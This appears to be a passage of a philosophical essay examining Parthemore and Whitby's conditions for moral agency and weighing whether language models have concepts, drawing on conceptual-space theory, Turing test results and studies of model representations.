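### Necessary, but not by definition

Parthemore and Whitby say they believe their five conditions are "necessary", but also call them "descriptive rather than stipulative". These claims can both be true. Water necessarily contains hydrogen, but chemists discovered this and didn't make it true by definition. However, Parthemore and Whitby also say they aren't ruling out that something could be a moral agent without being alive, which would be impossible if life is necessary for moral agency.

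They seem to be making the weaker claim that all the moral agents we know of meet the conditions, and that anyone who claims to have found an exception therefore has to explain it. On this reading, they can't dismiss a candidate just because it isn't alive, but can only ask its defenders to justify their claim. Semler asks defenders of the consciousness requirement to justify that requirement. Each side puts the burden of proof on the other, which doesn't settle who is right.

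Parthemore and Whitby also support some of their conditions better than others. They ask how anyone could hold an agent responsible if it had no concept of right and wrong, or no awareness of itself as the one who acted. These questions support both requirements, because blaming someone involves expecting them to understand what they did. The idea of blame gives no similar reason to require that an agent produce its own cells.

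### Mapping an agent's morality

Parthemore and Whitby offer three signs for recognising a moral agent, adapted from Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels's work on concepts in animals. A moral agent can reason from particular cases to general principles and back again. She uses this ability flexibly, especially in new situations. She also shows surprise or frustration when someone violates her moral expectations. For example, a girl who objects to her brother reading her diary might work out that she shouldn't read a friend's messages, and then be indignant when the friend reads hers.

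Parthemore and Whitby describe the signs without mentioning life or consciousness, but they believe that an agent couldn't show the signs without meeting all five conditions. If a lifeless agent did show them, Parthemore and Whitby would have to give up a condition or argue that its behaviour was not what it seemed.

Parthemore and Whitby don't want anyone to turn the signs into a pass-or-fail test. Colin Allen and colleagues had suggested such a test in 2000, based on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human by exchanging typed messages. In their "Moral Turing Test", the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if interrogators can't identify it. Parthemore and Whitby object that this approach gives too little weight to how an agent reaches its results. They also argue that Turing intended his game as a thought experiment to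 make people reconsider what thinking is, not as a working test of intelligence.

Their main objection is that a pass-or-fail test for moral agency would be "grossly unethical", because people would draw too many unwarranted conclusions about an agent that failed it. They add that nobody has seriously proposed a general test of this kind for humans. But the law does make some sharp distinctions. In England, a child under ten can't be guilty of a crime, and courts decide whether a defendant was insane. These rules are crude, but they protect people from blame they don't deserve.

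Parthemore and Whitby propose a map of an agent's "moral space" instead of a test. This space is the part of the agent's conceptual space that contains its moral concepts and the relations between them. They would map it with Gärdenfors's geometry and Parthemore's mind-mapping software. A map might show that someone doesn't regard lies of omission as lies. That would be more informative than a pass or a fail, but the software relies on people to draw their own concepts, so a con artist could fake a good map. The map also can't show how well developed a moral space must be before blame is fair, so someone would still have to set that threshold.

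### How much depends on Parthemore's theory of concepts

The mapping proposal depends on the unified conceptual space theory, but most of the argument doesn't. The definition of a moral agent and the claim about right reasons don't involve any theory of concepts. The step from "Bryce shouldn't hit me" to "I shouldn't hit Bryce" needs concepts that can recombine, and Fodor's symbols recombine at least as well as Parthemore's regions. Theories that treat concepts purely as abilities have more trouble explaining this step, but only because they have trouble explaining productivity in general.

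Semler's position is good evidence that the concept requirement doesn't depend on Parthemore's theory. Semler rejects the consciousness requirement and has a looser account of concepts, on which having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately. Yet Semler still holds that toddlers aren't moral agents because they lack moral concepts.

The unified theory helps explain how the required concepts fit together. The axis of generality connects a principle with its particular cases, and the axis of abstraction leads from an action to thoughts about it. The theory also makes it easier to understand what an implicit concept of a concept could be, because people often have abilities they can't describe. On a theory like Fodor's, it is less clear what having a concept only implicitly would mean. But the argument requires only the ability to reflect on one's thoughts,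 whether or not we call that ability a concept.

### Whether moral agency is the right question

In their 2013 paper *What Makes Any Agent a Moral Agent?* (Lund University's records have "When is" in place of "What makes"), Parthemore and Whitby say that asking whether an artefact could be a moral agent is a useful way into the subject, but ultimately misleading. In *Assessing Agency, Moral and Otherwise*, Parthemore calls such questions red herrings. He cares about what makes anything an agent, and what makes some agents moral agents, whatever their origins.

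Behdadi and Munthe go further and want to move the debate away from the conditions for moral agency altogether. They think its participants use the term in too many ways, and that the results do little to help people who have to make practical decisions. They would ask instead how far machines should take part in practices such as blaming and sharing responsibility. They admit that a rule that keeps machines out of these practices may also exclude some people who belong in them, while a rule that includes all those people may let in some machines.

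The argument about concepts still matters when the question is changed in this way. Anyone deciding whether to include a machine in the practice of blame will want to know whether it can understand an accusation, which depends partly on its concepts. Parthemore and Whitby could even drop the word "agency", since they define moral agency in terms of responsibility. Their claim would then be that we can fairly blame only those who can think of what they did as wrong and as something they did themselves.

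## Whether AI systems have concepts

In 2012, Parthemore and Whitby concluded that no machine they knew of met their standard for moral agency. One of their conditions was the sophisticated use of concepts, so their conclusion raises the more basic question of whether a machine can have concepts at all.

### The machines of 2012

The most ambitious system they discussed was LIDA, a general design for an artificial mind. It follows the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which mental contents compete and the winner becomes available to the whole system. In each cycle, LIDA updates its picture of the situation, broadcasts the part that most needs attention, and chooses an action. Two of its researchers, Uma Ramamurthy and Stan Franklin, called the broadcast step the "consciousness phase". They thought that a LIDA-based robot with a "self system" might be close to being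 conscious.

Parthemore and Whitby found it unclear whether such a system was suitably embodied, really alive or the right sort of conceptual agent. They were more confident in Zlatev's warning that a model of something is not the thing itself. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated pocket calculator really does add, so the warning rules out machine concepts only if having a concept is more like making someone wet than like adding. Parthemore's view that concepts are abilities suggests that it is more like adding.

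They did not object to machines as such, and thought a moral agent could have a very strange history. They mentioned Swampman, an imaginary double of a living person, formed by chance in a swamp. If Swampman's origins don't disqualify him, an AI system shouldn't be disqualified merely because it was trained on billions of words before it saw a dog.

Parthemore and Whitby also distinguished what a machine is from how people should treat it. They thought it immoral to kick an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, even though an AIBO is not a moral agent. It looks only a little like a dog, but it behaves somewhat like one and, most importantly, has a dog's role in its owner's life. They argued that kicking it would be wrong even if this never led anyone to hurt a real dog.

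Parthemore and Whitby worried that people are tempted to make the opposite mistake with military robots, holding them responsible because they seem autonomous. But engineers may call a robot "autonomous" merely because nobody is controlling it at that moment. Parthemore and Whitby wanted people to assign such robots no responsibility. They criticised the phrase "killed by a drone" because it leaves out the soldier who used the drone.

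The feelings a machine provokes are poor evidence of what it can think. People had heartfelt conversations with ELIZA, an early chatbot that mostly turned their own statements into questions.

### When to credit an agent with concepts

Better evidence has to come from what an agent does. In *The Genesis and Evolution of Concepts Within the Evolution of Cognition*, Parthemore separates the question of what it is to have concepts from that of when we should credit an agent with them. To answer the second, he uses the three signs from Newen and Bartels that he and Whitby also adapted for moral agency. In the original version, the agent derives new general classes from particular instances, does so flexibly in new situations, and shows surprise when it makes a mistake.

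His example is Alex, a grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained to answer questions about objects. Alex could say whether two things matched in colour, shape or material. Parthemore agrees with Pepperberg, and with Newen and Bartels, that Alex had concepts. He adds that Alex showed no sign of episodic memory, the ability to recall a particular past event, so he doesn't think concepts require it.

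Any behaviour could in principle come from a giant look-up table that pairs every possible situation with a response. Parthemore therefore argues that we should credit an agent with concepts when the simplest explanation of its behaviour is that it makes different choices in the same circumstances because it has reflected on its past experience. In a footnote, he excludes any "pre-programmed, fixed learning mechanism".

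A look-up table can't explain how a modern chatbot works. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible strings of twenty words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could store a reply to each. But this doesn't show that the chatbot reflects on anything, because many kinds of mechanism are neither look-up tables nor minds.

The footnote's exclusion is harder to apply. Engineers choose an AI system's learning procedure, which is usually fixed. But the rules by which brain cells strengthen their connections may be largely fixed too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack concepts. The exclusion makes more sense if it covers only systems whose designers have decided in advance what the systems can learn.

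### Protoconcepts and the problem of building in too much

Parthemore has a related reason for denying that hard-wired concepts are really concepts. He thinks people are born with a few protoconcepts, which dispose them to see the world as containing objects, happenings and properties. They also have a basic sensitivity to space and time, and some simple ways of joining and comparing things. In *The case for protoconcepts*, he argues that protoconcepts are too few to be productive, too general for experience to revise, and not under the agent's control. A child can revise her concept of a fish when she learns that whales aren't fish, but no experience could lead her to give up seeing the world in terms of objects.

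In the same paper, he argues that AI programs were not yet intelligent partly because "they build too much in". He cites the frame problem, which early AI researchers faced when they tried to write down all the information a program needed. A program with a rule for moving a cup also needs to be told that moving it doesn't change its colour, or the colour of anything else, and there is no end to such facts. He also quotes Fodor's 2001 complaint that no machine could translate everyday English into everyday Italian, summarise texts, or learn much except "statistical generalizations".

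Large language models, which are now routinely used to translate and summarise, learn by predicting missing or upcoming words in enormous quantities of text. Parthemore addressed one such system in *Intelligence, super-intelligence, superintelligence++, and ChatGPT*, a paper in the proceedings of the 2023 AISB convention. But his main accounts of concepts are older than these systems, so applying them to language models takes some inference.

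The complaint about building in too much applies poorly to language models, because nobody writes their knowledge of cups into them. They lack an infant's innate sense of objects and happenings, but they could pick up these categories from grammar. Parthemore notes that in English the categories roughly match nouns and verbs, with adjectives and adverbs for properties. Learning them this way would reverse the order in which he thinks concepts and language develop, since a child must have the categories before learning any grammar. But if his theory can allow for Swampman, this reversal alone shouldn't rule out a model.

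When training ends, developers usually freeze a model's weights, the numerical settings that store what it has learned, so its concepts might seem hard-wired from then on. But a frozen model can still combine its concepts in endless new ways, which protoconcepts are too few to do, and it can revise them temporarily. If a user explains that her family calls any meal of leftovers a "Tuesday", the model can work out what "two Tuesdays in a row" means. It loses the new meaning when the conversation ends, unless the system around it keeps a record. In Parthemore's terms, a concept revised this way is neither a protoconcept nor quite a normal concept, and whether it counts as a concept depends mainly on the third property, control.

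### The geometry of language models

Language models resemble Gärdenfors's theory in one way, because they also represent meanings as positions in a space. Jumbly Grindrod, a philosopher at Reading, explains the method in the same proceedings. A model assigns each word a long list of numbers, which act as coordinates, and words that people use in similar ways end up close together. Newer models also adjust the coordinates to the sentence, so "bank" has a different position beside "river" than beside "loan".

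There is evidence that this arrangement resembles ours. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) compared the positions of about 20,000 words in language models with those of the corresponding items in a separate space built from a graph of linked entities. The researchers aligned the two spaces and checked whether each word landed near its counterpart. Larger and better models matched more closely. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that models' representations of concepts converge on a structure that stays the same across contexts, and that this structure predicts how well the models perform on other tasks. This is some evidence for systematicity, which requires an agent to use the same concept in many contexts.

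Gärdenfors proposed conceptual spaces as a layer between neural networks and symbols in AI. He has since written a book, *Kan AI tänka?* ("Can AI think?"), and discusses how human thought differs from that of animals and AI systems in a Lund University podcast. His spaces are hard to learn from data because each dimension must have a meaning, as hue and brightness do, whereas a single coordinate in a language model usually has no obvious meaning. *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023) tried to address this by having models rank things by a particular feature, such as the sweetness of foods. The results suggest that large enough models could supply usable conceptual spaces.

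Finding Gärdenfors's convex regions in a language model would not prove that the model has concepts. In a standard language model, the last step gives each word a score that is a linear function of the model's internal state *h*. "Dog" scores higher than "cat" when (u_dog − u_cat)·h is greater than some constant, where u_dog and u_cat are the weights for the two words. This is the same kind of inequality that gives Gärdenfors's colours their straight borders, so the region where "dog" scores highest is always convex, even in a model with random weights that has learned nothing.

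Similarity also leaves out much of a concept's role. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, so a simple model gives them similar vectors, but anyone with the concepts can infer that a hot thing isn't cold. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner note that a concept's role includes complex patterns of inference like this one, and they consider it debatable whether similarity between vectors is enough to provide them.

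Their second paper, *The Way Forward* (2024), also points out that researchers often train a separate program to read information from a model's internal activity, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information. If someone throws wooden letters that spell a word into a pond, a good enough device might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. To find out whether a model uses a pattern, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. This kind of evidence should matter more to Parthemore than any map, because he thinks concepts are abilities as well as regions.

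Concepts must also be about something, and it isn't obvious how a system that has only seen text could think about Nairobi. Grindrod's answer uses Gareth Evans's distinction between the "producers" of a name, who know the person or place it stands for, and the "consumers", who pick it up from others. Someone who has only read about Nairobi can still refer to it. Grindrod argues that language models are pure consumers. This explains how their words could refer to things, but having a concept requires more than that, since a person can use a name correctly with almost no idea what it stands for.

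### New situations and mistakes

Behaviour gives more direct evidence. In 2012, Parthemore and Whitby remarked that machines had still not quite met Turing's modest prediction that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona, so they were right only 27% of the time. This result makes the 2012 remark out of date but has little effect on Parthemore and Whitby's argument, since they never thought Turing's game was a test of intelligence.

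Success on tests can also mislead. Millière and Buckner describe a study in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds at predicting what someone with a false belief would do, such as look for a toy where she left it after someone else has moved it. Small changes to the stories made its performance much worse. The standard stories were probably in its training text. The answers of Alex the parrot are better evidence in this respect, because he had not learned from text written by people who already had the concepts.

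Work on unsolved problems is harder to explain as memorisation. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, note that mathematicians already work with language models to find new results. A model can't have memorised a result that nobody had found. Millière and Buckner also argue that memorisation can't account for everything these models do. They add that failures, like successes, can be misleading, because a person who makes a mistake through inattention may still have the ability.

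This is evidence of flexibility in new situations, though the mathematicians may supply some of that flexibility. If an agent returns to the same position in a game and tries something else because its last attempt failed, it is doing what Parthemore describes, unless he means something more by "reflection". A language model may need a file that records its earlier attempts to do this, much as people think better with a notebook. Parthemore locates concepts in the interaction between an agent and its environment, so relying on a file fits his account, though it might worry someone who thinks concepts are in the head.

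Surprise at mistakes is the hardest sign to judge. During training, the training program measures how improbable each correct word was according to the model. A word with a probability of 1 in 100 has a "surprisal" of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this number. But this measurement doesn't show that the model itself recognises a mistake.

In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) explains that to recognise a mistake, an agent has to treat its earlier claim as a commitment and withdraw it because it was wrong. Producing a different answer after new input isn't enough. One way to test this would be to challenge a model's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. A model that only reacts to new input will change its answer in both cases, but one that responds to reasons will defend its correct answers and should also correct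 any other claims that depended on a mistake.

### Control, needs and bodies

Parthemore's remaining requirements concern the agent that uses the concepts. He says that an agent must direct their use itself, and current models seem to do this to a fair degree. Although a language model does nothing until someone prompts it, a model working on a long task writes its own plans and brings up ideas that nobody mentioned. If it is organising an outdoor wedding and brings up tents when nobody has mentioned rain, it is using the concept RAIN much as a person does who packs an umbrella on a dry evening. The couple gave the model its goal, but a human wedding planner also gets her goals from her clients, and an agent can control its use of concepts without choosing its own aims.

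It is harder to say what would make anything matter to a machine. Many language models contain a mechanism called "attention", which weighs how relevant each word is to the others. This selects what is useful for prediction, whereas on Parthemore's account an agent notices water because it is thirsty. A robot that looks for its charger when its battery runs low does have a state that, like thirst, changes what it looks for. If that is enough, cheap robot vacuum cleaners meet the condition. If the robot must also feel something like thirst, the condition requires consciousness.

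Engineers can also give a language model control of a body by connecting it to a robot. Parthemore and Whitby accept that an agent in a simulation is embodied only in a weak sense, but control over a physical robot would satisfy much of their requirement for embodiment. It would do little to meet their requirement of life, because the robot doesn't make its own parts and the model can control another robot if the first is crushed. A machine that continuously built and repaired the hardware it ran on would come closer to autopoiesis.

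A body could still improve a model's concepts without making it alive. A system that has only read about ice relies on people's reports that ice is slippery. A system that walks on ice can predict that it will keep its balance, then correct that prediction when it falls.

### Understanding without consciousness

Parthemore and Whitby hold that there are no concepts without consciousness, so on their view, showing that AI systems lack consciousness would settle the question. But nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that no definitive answer is possible while researchers disagree about which conditions are sufficient for consciousness. Overgaard and Kirkeby-Hinrup (2024) also consider it too early to judge.

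Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that we don't have to wait. They distinguish the structure of meaning, which consists of the relations between concepts, from the conscious experience of meaning. When Évariste Galois introduced the mathematical idea of a group, it already had consequences that mathematicians discovered only later. Meaning can therefore exist without anyone experiencing it, and they hold that a language model understands meaning if it responds to this structure. The example doesn't establish the last step, because an algebra textbook also contains the structure but understands nothing. Their case depends on what models do with the structure, such as translating an unfamiliar poem in the style of another poet.

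They also answer the objection that a model has no contact with the world. They argue that people serve as its sense organs, because our texts carry traces of what we have seen and done, and that human perception is also indirect. This is a good reply to the claim that a model's words can't be about anything, but a weaker one to Parthemore, who thinks that concepts develop as an agent acts and finds out what happens.

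They are less consistent about behaviour. They discuss John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that his written replies seem to come from a native speaker. They agree with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese, because the rulebook contains no model of what the symbols mean. But they also write that if something reproduces all the behaviour that goes with a mental ability, we shouldn't call it a simulation. By that standard, the room would understand Chinese. Their verdict on the room is more convincing than this standard. Like Parthemore's reply to the look-up table, it makes understanding depend on what happens inside a system.

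Some of their evidence comes from quantum cognition, which uses the mathematics of quantum physics to describe how people combine concepts. Meaningful combinations break certain rules of classical probability, much as the pet fish breaks the rules for combining prototypes, and the researchers report that text from language models has a similar structure. But a system that imitated human writing well would reproduce such patterns whether or not it understood them.

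Even so, Parthemore's treatment of Alex gives them some support. He credits the parrot with concepts because of its behaviour, without first establishing that it was conscious. Anyone who finds a language model's behaviour equally convincing must either conclude that the model is conscious too or give up the claim that concepts require consciousness.
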